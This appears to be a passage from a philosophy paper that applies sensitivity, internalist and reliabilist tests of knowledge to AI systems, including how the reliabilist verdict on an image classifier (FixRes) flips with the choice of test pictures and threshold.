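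In the Oslo case, sensitivity runs into trouble at the step about luck because its verdict, as with Rome, depends on whether the imagined move came before or after training. Internalists divide at the last step, over how much access the model has to its own grounds. The model can generate a good reason for its answer, that reference works agree on Oslo, but this may not be the reason it gave that answer, since models' descriptions of how they reached an answer can be wrong. Some internalists will doubt that the model has access to anything at all.

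The deepest disagreement is over the first step, whether the system has beliefs. Anyone who thinks networks have no beliefs will put "doesn't know" in every cell of the last three columns, however accurate the networks are.

### The same label, justified and unjustified

If we assess FixRes on the same photograph of the bridge, with the same calculation, but change the range from the new pictures to the original ones, its reliability rises from 89.6 to 95.5 per cent. The interval on the new pictures ends at 91.8 and the one on the original pictures starts at 94.0, so a threshold of 93 falls between them and the reliabilist verdict changes from unjustified to justified.

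The reversal is this clear only for thresholds between about 92 and 94 per cent. The result on the new pictures would be inconclusive at 90 per cent, as would the result on the original pictures at 95. Which interval is better to use depends on where the photograph came from. If someone took it last week, the new pictures are the better guide, because they show how the network performs on freshly collected pictures. The choice makes no difference for E, since both of E's intervals lie above 95 per cent.
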